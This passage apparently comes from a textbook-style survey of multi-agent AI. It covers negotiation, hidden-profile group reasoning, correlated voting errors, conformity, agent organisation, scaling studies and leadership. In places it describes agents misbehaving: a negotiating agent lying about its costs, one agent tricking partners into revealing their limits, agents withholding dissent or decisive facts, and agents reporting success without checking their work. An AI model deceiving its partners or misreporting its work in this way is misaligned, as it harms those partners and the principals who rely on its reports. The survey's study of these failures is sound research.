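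Honesty can reduce an agent's own gain. Suppose A and B have agreed to use the Nash solution, and A claims its rental is worth 60 when it is worth 40. The lie raises A's result from 70 to about 75.7 and lowers B's by about 13.3 points. Keeping quiet about the rental would be different, because negotiators commonly keep their limits private. In the 2025 competition, the agent that earned the most points in the two contracts hid its reasoning, yet its partners gave it the second-highest satisfaction ratings. Inject+Voss, which tricked its partners into revealing their limits, ranked in the bottom 12% for satisfaction.

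Lies also put the relationship at risk. If B discovers the truth about the rental and insists on even splits from then on, A loses 20 points a week compared with the honest trade, so each such week cancels the profit from three and a half weeks of lying. The competition could not measure this damage directly because no negotiation affected later ones, so it used the partner's satisfaction as a substitute. Those ratings came from AI agents, though they correlated moderately well with people's ratings (0.58) in a separate check by Vaccaro and colleagues.

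Satisfaction with a deal is a poor measure of how much a party gained from it. Employees in Project Deal rated their deals as fair whichever model had bargained for them, and a friendly agent could leave its partner content with a bad price. A tester who knows what a deal is worth to each side can calculate the gains directly and use the ratings to judge the relationship.

The right balance also depends on what the agent's principal wants. A's owner might gladly give up some time on the machine to keep B's goodwill until they have renewed the licence. If nobody has told A this, it may win the extra day with the van and leave its owner worse off.

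## Group discussion and joint decisions

Some choices bind all three members of the workshop, such as what to buy with their shared savings. To decide well, they need to pool what they know and combine what they want. They may share every fact and still want different things, or they may quickly agree on an option that all of them would reject if each knew what the others know.

### Hidden profiles

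Since 1985, psychologists have used the hidden-profile task to study how groups pool knowledge. Each member receives some facts that everyone shares, which favour a wrong option, and some that nobody else has. Only the combined facts point to the right option, and members don't know in advance who knows what.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks for language models. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows one of these facts:

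- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire is blocking the truck.

No single fact rules out a destination. Together, the first two mean the bridge is about to flood, and the other two suggest problems with East Town's supplies and route. The right answer is North Hill, which still has a driveway.

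The table shows the percentage of correct choices. People and GPT-4.1 did the same three tasks.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | Individuals given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| Mean of 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2–21.7 (range) | 30.1 | 80.7 |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at reasoning from the full set of facts but worse at bringing the facts together. People also find it hard to bring facts together, and across 65 studies summarised in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), human groups spent much more time on facts everyone already knew than on facts only one member had.

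In further experiments on 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time. When the software made each agent disclose everything it knew at the start, this rose to 92.6%. The agents could therefore use the facts but seldom volunteered them or asked for them. Accuracy rose to 80.0% when, in two opening rounds, each agent instead had to share one or two facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong.

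These models date from 2025, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already reached 67.1% after discussion. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) also identified a weakness in HiddenBench. A small model given only the private facts chose correctly 91.3% of the time, more often than when it had all the facts. An agent could therefore do well by trusting facts that few others know, but this rule would fail if the rare facts were misleading.

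Imel and colleagues wrote 480 tasks in which useful and misleading facts could each be common or private. On average across these tasks, keeping the rarest facts was no better than keeping a random selection. The models also gave extra weight to facts labelled as known to many agents. Removing or shuffling these labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points in tasks built like a classic hidden profile.

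### Majority voting and shared errors

A group can also vote without discussion. The Condorcet jury theorem describes when this works well. In the version given by *Bridging Dependence* (2026), an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If they vote independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. The majority's probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

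Suppose three voters are each independently right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five voters, this rises to 68.3%. The effect reverses when voters are usually wrong: if three voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Voting before discussion therefore cannot solve a hidden profile, in which the facts that all members share mislead them.

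The theorem also requires independent errors. If three copies of a model always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one copy. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept claims, solutions, programs and answers. Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer gained almost nothing, because its errors nearly always coincided.

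Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related. If the average correlation between the errors of n voters is r, their votes are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent, and the best single model scored 71.8%. More voters cannot solve this, since the formula never exceeds 1/r. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

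### Conformity and useful changes of mind

Discussion makes members' answers less independent because members can influence one another. Conformity, which means adopting an answer because others hold it, is useful when a group only needs to agree, for example on which side of the room to store the tools. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that some capable models can reach such arbitrary agreements in larger groups than people usually manage. When one answer is better, the value of following others depends on what they know.

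Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step. Without step-by-step reasoning, they conformed 16.4% of the time when arbitrary labels put the others in the model's own "Group Blue" and 4.2% when the labels put them in "Group Green". In classic experiments, people conformed much less when one other person gave the right answer. The models did not show this drop when the participant who gave the right answer was in the same group as the majority.

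An agent may also change its mind without any influence from others. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions. On questions where they disagreed, 37% of answers changed when each agent reconsidered alone. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer when the agents saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

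Individual answers improved slightly when agents also saw the others' reasoning, but the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents exchanged reasoning or reconsidered alone. Changes of mind, and even agreement, are therefore weak evidence of whether the discussion helped.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical account of when a discussion can overturn a wrong majority. An agent that disagrees with the majority withholds its dissent with probability c and states the majority's answer instead. When it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Voiced dissent makes agents reconsider. The rate at which this corrects wrong answers, minus the rate at which it spoils right ones, is γ. A small correct minority can grow only if

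(1 − c)γ > ca, which means c < γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the minority grows if agents withhold dissent less than about 55% of the time. If agents adopt the majority's answer more readily (a = 0.9), this limit falls to 40%.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent for its answer twice, once in the discussion and once in a query where the agent was told that nobody would see its answer. They do not claim that the second answer reveals a belief. On a hidden-profile task, groups further above their limit gained less from discussion. Withholding fell when agents were told to answer honestly and rose when they were told to value cohesion.

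Models that reason before answering hid disagreement less often, but they often adopted the majority's answer in private too. They also tended to share facts that supported their own choice and withhold facts that pointed to the right one. The older GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive facts more often and gained more from discussion. Agents could exchange only recommendations and single clues in a fixed format, so the experiment does not show what unrestricted discussion might achieve.

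Assigning someone to disagree does not always help. In the HiddenBench experiments, one dissenting agent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Human discussion is also an imperfect standard. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with chats between small models. The groups had to decide which cards to turn over to test a logical rule. The models followed majorities more, settled on an answer earlier and brought up fewer of the choices that only one member had made. Yet 48% of human groups ended with an average score below their best member's starting score, compared with 22% to 41% of model groups, depending on the models.

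### When preferences form a cycle

A group may share all its knowledge and still have no clear way to combine what its members want. Suppose the workshop can afford a drill, a heater or a lock, and the members rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drill | Heater | Lock |
| B | Heater | Lock | Drill |
| C | Lock | Drill | Heater |

A and C prefer the drill to the heater, A and B prefer the heater to the lock, and B and C prefer the lock to the drill. Each option loses to another by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, even though each member's own ranking is consistent.

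If the group votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the option left out of the first vote wins. For example, if the first vote is between the drill and the heater, the drill wins but then loses to the lock, which is A's last choice. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the result. A can also get a better result by voting for the heater in the first round, even though it prefers the drill, because the heater then wins both votes. A tester who took A's votes as a record of its preferences would be misled.

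The problem would not arise if the three were deciding how much to spend and each preferred amounts closer to its own ideal. The middle member's ideal would then win a majority vote against any other amount. But with the rankings in the table, any rule that treats all members and all options alike must end in a tie. The members would have to negotiate, draw lots or take turns. A tester should not count the lack of a majority winner as a failure of their discussion.

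### AI as a mediator

An AI system can also help people make joint decisions without being a member of the group. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known early example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine of 2024. Participants first write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement. The participants then criticise it, and the system revises it.

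*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. It also reports the objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. A statement that everyone endorses can also leave out the most important disagreement or rest on a false belief that everyone shares.

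*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, because participants in earlier systems still had to read, write and keep returning to the discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 assisted people during a live chat by summarising the discussion, prompting quiet members and arguing for alternatives when agreement came too quickly. The 138 groups of three people had to choose the best of three job candidates in a hidden-profile task, and GPT-5 did not know which candidate was best.

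All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups assisted by GPT-5, compared with 32.6% of unassisted groups. Whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference to this result. But assisted groups were more likely to vote unanimously, and the measure counted only unanimous groups as correct, so some of the gain may have come from more agreement rather than better judgment. Even when GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members mentioned on average only 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without help. Imel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which an AI facilitator increased sharing without improving decisions, so the benefit probably depends on the task and the design.

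### Recording an agent's part in a discussion

A scenario that records only the final decision will miss much of this. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents medical and disaster-response problems in which one agent had misleading information. The groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time. Many of the false claims they kept did not affect the current question but could mislead them on the next one.

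Córdova and colleagues sorted messages into requests for information, specific facts, vague claims, proposals about how to decide, and agreement. A tester could use the same categories. Because the tester hands out the facts, they could also check which of its private facts an agent shared and whether it withheld those that counted against the option it favoured. The tester also needs to check whether an agent's questions are likely to bring out new information. "What do you know about the bridge?" may do so, while "Are we all agreed?" probably won't.

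To measure how discussion changes an agent's mind, the tester needs the agent's private answers before and after it hears from the others, and a comparison run in which it reconsiders alone. A correct new answer does not show that the agent changed its mind for a good reason, since it may have followed a majority that happened to be right. The tester could therefore show the agent the same majority opinion with and without a relevant new fact. An agent that changes its mind only when it gets the fact is responding to evidence.

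An agent can accept a lost vote without conforming to the majority's opinion. Suppose the group votes for the lock, and A, who wanted the drill, agrees to fit the lock. A can keep saying that the drill was the better purchase, as long as it pays its share and fits the lock on time. It should reopen the question if it learns something new, such as that the landlord is about to replace the door, but not at every meeting. An agent that accepted any result would also pass this test, so the tester could add a vote that B and C hold without telling A, and see whether A objects.

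## Organising a group

After A, B and C have voted for a lock, someone has to buy it, someone has to fit it, and all three need keys. Organising a group means dividing work into parts, assigning them, settling who talks to whom, noticing when something has failed, and changing these arrangements when they stop working. A model such as MOISE+ can represent an organisation, but someone still has to design it.

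### Hierarchies, teams, markets and coalitions

Groups can assign work in several ways, and many real organisations combine them.

| Form | Who assigns the work | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | A coordinator, who also combines the results | Everyone waits for the coordinator and suffers from its mistakes | Work that splits cleanly but needs checking and combining |
| Team | The members, by agreement | Many conversations | Small groups whose parts depend closely on each other |
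| Market | Whoever has a task chooses among bidders | An announcement and a round of bids for every task | Many separate tasks, and members whose skills and free time vary |
| Coalition | Some members, who join up for one task and then part | Finding the right partners | Occasional tasks that need several skills at once |

A group of ten needs 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 links if every member is in contact with every other, but only 9 if all contact goes through one coordinator. For a group of twenty, the figures are 190 and 19. In the group of ten, the coordinator has nine links either way, so the hierarchy saves time for the other members but not for the coordinator. If the coordinator drops out, the remaining members have no links to one another.

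A coalition needs few links once it exists, but there are many possible coalitions to choose from. Ten agents can form 1,023 different coalitions, counting single agents and the whole ten, and forty agents can form over a trillion.

### The Contract Net

The best-known market for programs is the Contract Net, which Smith (1980) introduced in *The Contract Net Protocol*. An agent with a task to hand out acts as its manager, and the agent that carries it out is the contractor. These roles apply to one task at a time, so an agent can be a manager for one job and a contractor for another. If A wants the lock fitted, the steps are:

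1. **Announce.** A describes the job, says who is eligible (anyone with a drill), what a bid should contain (hours needed and earliest start) and when bidding closes.
2. **Bid.** B offers to do it in two hours tomorrow, and C in three hours today.
3. **Award.** A picks C because it wants the door secure tonight, and sends C the details.
4. **Report.** C tells A when the lock is on, perhaps after an interim report that the door needs a new plate.

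C may subcontract part of the job and so become a manager too, which means the market can produce a temporary hierarchy. With one manager and nine bidders, a job takes up to 12 messages: one announcement, nine bids, an award and a final report. The eligibility rule reduces the number of messages by keeping unsuitable agents from bidding.

In Smith's example, a network of sensors tracks vehicles. Managers want sensors spread across their area, while each sensor prefers the nearest manager. The announcement and the bid let each side choose by its own standard.

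The protocol also covers failures. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the job again. If nobody bids, the manager can ask why. Busy agents may bid later, so the manager should wait for them, but if no agent is eligible, it may need to relax its conditions. When most agents are busy, idle ones can advertise themselves instead of waiting for job announcements.

Awarding jobs one at a time can still produce a poor overall result. Suppose B bids 4 hours for job 1 and 3 for job 2, while C bids 5 and 8. The manager announces job 1 first and gives it to B, the lower bidder. B is now busy, so job 2 goes to C. The two jobs take 12 hours of work in total, whereas giving job 1 to C and job 2 to B would have taken 8.

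| Assignment | Total hours of work | Hours until both jobs are done |
|---|---|---|
| B does job 1, C does job 2 | 12 | 8 |
| C does job 1, B does job 2 | 8 | 5 |
| B does both in turn | 7 | 7 |

Choosing B for job 1 saves one hour on that job but adds five hours to job 2. If each agent can take only one job, the best assignment takes 8 hours of work, and the manager can find it by collecting bids for both jobs before awarding either. Giving both jobs to B, if that is allowed, takes the least work, but the jobs finish two hours later than if B and C share them. A manager therefore has to know whether its principal cares more about labour or about time.

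Bids can also mislead. Vidal's *Contract Net Task Allocation* notes that the standard protocol does not specify how much to bid, and suggests bidding the marginal cost, which is how much the new task adds to the cost of the agent's existing tasks. If B is already driving to the supplier, collecting a second parcel adds almost nothing to its costs. A selfish agent might instead bid for everything and carry out only the most profitable jobs. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the protocol to set a price in advance for backing out of a contract.

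Smith recommends the Contract Net for problems that break down into fairly independent subtasks. Two agents who have to redesign the same part together would gain little from bidding for halves of it.

### When more agents help

The same condition appears in experiments with language models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every system had the same total computing budget, so each member of a group could do less than an agent working alone. The table shows the single agents' average score in per cent, and how much higher or lower the groups scored in relative terms. The independent agents never communicated, and the software simply put their answers together.

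| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator | Full contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Across all six benchmarks, using a group changed performance by an average of −0.3%. On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, groups with a coordinator performed 19.2% worse. The effect depended far more on the kind of task than on how the group was organised.

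The agents' records show why. In the financial tasks, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and placing the blocks. When a group did the same task, one agent was assigned to research the recipe, although looking it up was instantaneous, a second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did anything useful.

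Kim and colleagues propose that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding others tends to make results worse. Most of the table fits this threshold, though full contact still helped a little with office tasks, where single agents scored 62.9%. The statistical effect behind the threshold also became uncertain when Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six benchmarks. The threshold is a useful rule of thumb, but a group could still outperform a single agent above it if the task divides well.

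Small groups communicated about as much with a coordinator as with full contact, averaging 27.7 and 26.1 turns respectively, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Groups with both a coordinator and direct contact averaged 44.3 turns and had the most coordination failures. A curve fitted to these averages predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, although the researchers tested at most nine. In those tests, groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents did best with seven members and worse with more.

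Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failed coordination. Measured by tasks failed, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Having a coordinator check the work still seems to help.

With a larger budget, however, teams can outperform single agents. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports this for teams of up to sixteen, at a much higher cost. A careful mix of strong and weak models performed nearly as well as a team of strong ones and cost 70% less. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), computing per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. This measures only computing use, so it doesn't show that eight agents built the best software.

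### How groups fail

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published a taxonomy of failures in groups of language-model agents. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of agents at work into 14 failure modes in three categories. The table's examples of these modes come from a list in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

| Group | Some of the failure modes | What this might look like in the workshop |
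|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions | C fits the lock to the wrong door |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent | A knows the door is steel but doesn't tell C, who brings a wood drill |
| Verification | Stopping too early, approving faulty work | C reports success without trying the key |

The taxonomy helps locate faults, but not every failure it lists is social. A single agent can also ignore its instructions or stop too early. To find out how much the group's organisation contributed to the failures, a tester would have to give the same task to a single agent and count the same kinds of failure.

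According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough without sound organisation. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier round of the study, in which clearer roles and better coordination were not enough either. Later results are somewhat more encouraging about both better models and better organisation. On CooperBench, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents did almost as well as a single agent, and teams with a lead agent and shared notes did better than a single agent.

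### Conventions and roles that nobody assigned

People designed all the organisations in Kim and colleagues' study. An artificial general intelligence ought to be able to create its own, as people do when they start a club or share a flat. The simplest example is a convention, such as always putting finished work on the same side of a shelf.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models can settle on a shared convention without a central organiser. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and had no information that it belonged to a larger group. In groups of 24, three of the four models agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds,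 where a round is play across the whole group rather than one meeting of two agents. Groups as large as 200 also reached agreement.

Members' own preferences did not always predict the group's choice. When the only options were the letters Q and M, agents initially chose each about equally often, yet groups converged on one of them more often. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. After failing with M and then with Q, a Llama 3.1 agent returned to M 84.8% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it returned to Q only 45.1% of the time.

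Agents that always used the other letter could also overturn a convention. The share of the group they needed to make up ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. An agent that joins an established group might therefore change the group's conventions with very little support, or fail even with the support of most members.

Barrie and Törnberg objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may have learned about this well-known game from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that agents still have to adapt to the choices they meet during play. The reply seems right about which letter a group settles on, since knowing the game doesn't tell an agent what its partners will choose. The objection is stronger when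 applied to how agents reach agreement, because a model could have read that repeating a successful choice works.

Unlike agreeing on a letter, dividing labour requires members of a group to do different things. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a game that requires this. Each agent proposes a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Agents can't talk to each other, don't know how many others there are, and are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

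Suppose three agents each say 10 and the target total is 36. Their total of 30 is too low, so each adds 4 and the total becomes 42. If they all then subtract 4, the total returns to 30. If two of them keep their numbers fixed while the third adjusts, the group can approach the target.

Riedl tested for real coordination by comparing the records with shuffled versions that broke either the link between each agent and its guesses or the alignment in time between agents. Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents showed more stable individual differences when each agent had a made-up personality. They also moved together towards the target when the prompt also told them to think about what others might do. The success rate did not differ significantly between the three kinds of prompt, each tested on 200 groups. In a preliminary experiment with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member cut the odds of success by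 about 8%.

Groups succeeded more often when they combined individual differences with a common direction, so the patterns were probably not just noise. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should run such tests before they claim that a group is more than the sum of its parts. The agents found complementary roles within the game, but Riedl had already given them a reason to differ by writing their personalities and the instruction.

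### Large teams in 2026

Programming projects offer a harder test because the work changes as it proceeds. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the company Cursor first let agents of equal status claim tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and some kept others waiting by holding the lock too long or failing to release it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would. A less strict system removed the waiting, but agents then made small, safe changes and none took on the hard problems.

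Cursor's staff solved most of this by imposing a hierarchy. Planners explored the program and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents then worked for almost a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code, though the length of a program is a poor measure of its quality. The staff also removed a role for combining the work, because it caused more delays than it prevented.

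In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen agents write a compiler without a coordinator. The agents claimed tasks by writing small text files, and over about 2,000 sessions they produced a compiler that could build the Linux kernel. This method worked well while there were many separate faults to repair. But compiling the kernel was one giant task, and when the agents reached it, all sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

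Carlini broke the deadlock by redesigning the test. An existing compiler compiled most of the kernel's files and the new one compiled a random selection, so different agents found different bugs. He also assigned one agent to remove duplicate code and another to write documentation. The agents chose their next tasks, but a person supplied the new division of labour when the project needed one.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, went further by using up to 1,024 agents and no coordinator. Each agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and received the same instructions apart from its identification number. The agents had six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch without internet access. The table shows the percentage of tests the rebuilt program passed.

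| Agents | Mean of five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 33.9 |
| 8 | 20.7 | – |
| 32 | 26.5 | – |
| 128 | 28.8 | 50.9 |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1 |

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues let total computing grow with the group. For pandoc, going from 128 to 1,024 agents raised the maximum working time from 768 to 6,144 agent-hours and the score by 4.1 points. That may be worthwhile for someone in a hurry, but it uses a lot of computing for the improvement it brings.

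The agents worked out a good deal of their own organisation. In a group of eight, one changed its plans after discovering that another agent was doing the same work. In a group of 128, agents chose reviewers with relevant experience and went back to them later. Two agents agreed on a procedure for checking and merging code, which others adopted and then revised after some failures. With 1,024 agents, several specialised in combining code. An agent that had written code would ask a few of these specialists, take the first valid reply and cancel the other requests.

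That last arrangement resembles a small Contract Net, which the models may know from their training. These examples were also picked from very large records. A group of 1,024 agents produces far more exchanges than a group of eight, so an observer is more likely to find any given behaviour in it, even if individual agents behave the same way in both.

### Who organised the group

In most of these experiments, people and agents each supplied part of the organisation.

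| Study | What people supplied | What the agents worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | The letters, the pairing and the rewards | Which letter to use |
| Riedl | The game, the personalities and a hint to think about others | Who adjusts and by how much |
| Lin | Planners, workers and a judge | The tasks |
| Carlini | Task claims, tests and special roles | Which task to take next |
| Zhan and colleagues | A five-step work cycle, messaging and shared records | Subtasks, reviewers, specialists and handover rules |

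Zhan and colleagues have the best evidence of self-organisation, but they had already given their agents a work cycle of claiming a subtask, announcing it, checking the result and merging it. Cursor's agents had less support and failed in a group of only twenty. The two projects used different models as well as different tools, so the comparison can't show whether newer models are better organisers or just had better tools.

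One way to test whether a group organises itself is to remove part of the structure it was given and keep the rest. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) did this by removing assigned roles from teams of three agents, including the role of a planner that was not allowed to answer the question. For one model, gpt-oss-120b, all three agents gave their own final answer in 11.8% of first rounds with assigned roles and 82.1% without them. The teams had divided their work mostly because the roles required it.

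Another approach is to let agents choose roles that people would otherwise assign. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw what the earlier ones had finished before picking a role or sitting out. Groups of 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.875 this way, on a scale from 0.25 to 1, and 0.767 when a coordinator assigned the roles. In a pilot with a weaker model, groups whose members all chose at the same time scored lower (0.503) than groups with a coordinator (0.640), because agents duplicated each other's roles.

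The agents in the fixed order could also read finished work, while those under a coordinator worked in parallel. The fixed-order agents may therefore have done better because they had better information, rather than because they could choose their roles. The differences were much smaller in a separate comparison of free and fixed roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free roles (0.594 against 0.574), and GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). All the tasks were artificial and a language model graded them, so this is only modest evidence that stronger models benefit from choosing their own roles.

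Agents can also design an organisation before the work starts. In *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), hierarchies designed by a human expert gave the best results overall. Hierarchies generated by language models still beat earlier systems, but they tended to include unnecessary managers and layers when no second model criticised the design.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* acknowledges that it is still an open question whether larger models will pick up these skills on their own or need special training. A good test would disrupt the organisation partway through. It could remove a specialist, but in a large group the others may have enough spare capacity to carry on without reorganising. Changing the work so that the old arrangement no longer suits it would reveal more.

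Two of Kim and colleagues' tasks, financial analysis and crafting a wall, would work well as a pair, given one after the other. A group that can organise itself should divide the analysis among its agents but leave the wall to one of them. Nobody should tell the group which task divides well, and the tester should repeat the test with the order reversed. If the group assigns a researcher, an inventory checker and a builder to the wall, it is probably following a familiar pattern rather than organising itself to suit the task.

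## Leadership

When nobody has told a group how to divide its work, one member usually has to propose a plan and persuade the others to accept it. Leadership is influence that helps a group reach its goals. On this definition, an agent is not leading its team when it persuades them to pursue its own private goal instead.

Leadership differs from formal authority, which is a right to decide or give orders that comes from a contract, a rule or an appointment. If the landlord names A manager of the workshop and B and C carry on as before, A has authority but is not leading. C can lead without a title by persuading the other two to service the machine before a busy week. Leadership also differs from scheduling. A booking program can give B the machine at noon, but it cannot persuade B to come back if B thinks the slot is unfair and stops turning up.

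Some AI systems combine scheduling, leadership and formal authority. Fortune (2026) describes businesses that Andon Labs has handed over to AI agents. In each, a lead agent directs sub-agents that handle purchasing and customer messages, which is close to scheduling. At the company's San Francisco shop, the agent also hired two human workers, who can ignore it or quit, so it has to lead them. Andon Labs, their legal employer, keeps formal authority.

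Leading a group has several parts:

| Part | What a leader in the workshop might do |
|---|---|
| Setting direction | Propose finishing both Friday orders before anyone starts a new one |
| Matching people to tasks | Ask C to do the repair while B loads the van |
| Drawing out information | Ask whether anyone has heard from the supplier |
| Settling conflict | Get A and B to agree on alternate mornings at the machine |
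| Keeping members willing | Make sure that C, who worked late, gets the next evening off |

A group may already manage some leadership functions without a leader. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) cites the psychologists Richard Hackman and Richard Walton, who held that a leader should do "whatever is not being adequately handled for group needs". If the members are able and the task is clear, the leader may have nothing to do.

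### Measuring a leader's effect

A group can succeed under a poor leader because its members are capable. To separate the leader's effect from the members' abilities, researchers put the same leader in charge of several groups chosen at random. They compare each group's score with the score predicted from its members' individual abilities, then average the differences.

| Group | Actual score | Predicted score | Difference |
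|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| 2 | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| 3 | 66 | 59 | 7 |
| 4 | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The leader effect is (7 + 1 + 7 + 5) / 4 = 5 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from only four groups, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. The prediction should account for the leader's own skill at the task, or someone who is good at the puzzles will look like a good leader. Because all the groups used to make the predictions had leaders, an effect of zero means an average leader. Testing whether a group needs a leader requires running some groups without one.

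In *How Do You Identify A Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) used this method with 555 people in groups of three. Each manager led four random groups, which solved number, spatial and verbal problems. A group's score was the lowest of its scores on the three types, so the manager had to keep checking which type was lagging and move people to it. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the group's score by 0.23 standard deviations, after allowing for everyone's skill at the problems.

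Good managers wasted less of their workers' effort, with 8% of their workers on problems that could no longer raise the group's score at the end of the task, compared with 16% overall. They were also better at assigning people according to their relative strengths, and their groups kept up their performance near the end, when motivation can flag. Skill at allocating resources predicted success, while age, gender and ethnicity did not.

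A later version of the paper, *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025), adds evidence from a large retail firm, where stores with managers one standard deviation better had 25% higher sales. This is weaker evidence of causation than the experiment, since the firm may have assigned its best managers to its best stores.

### Human leaders with human and AI followers

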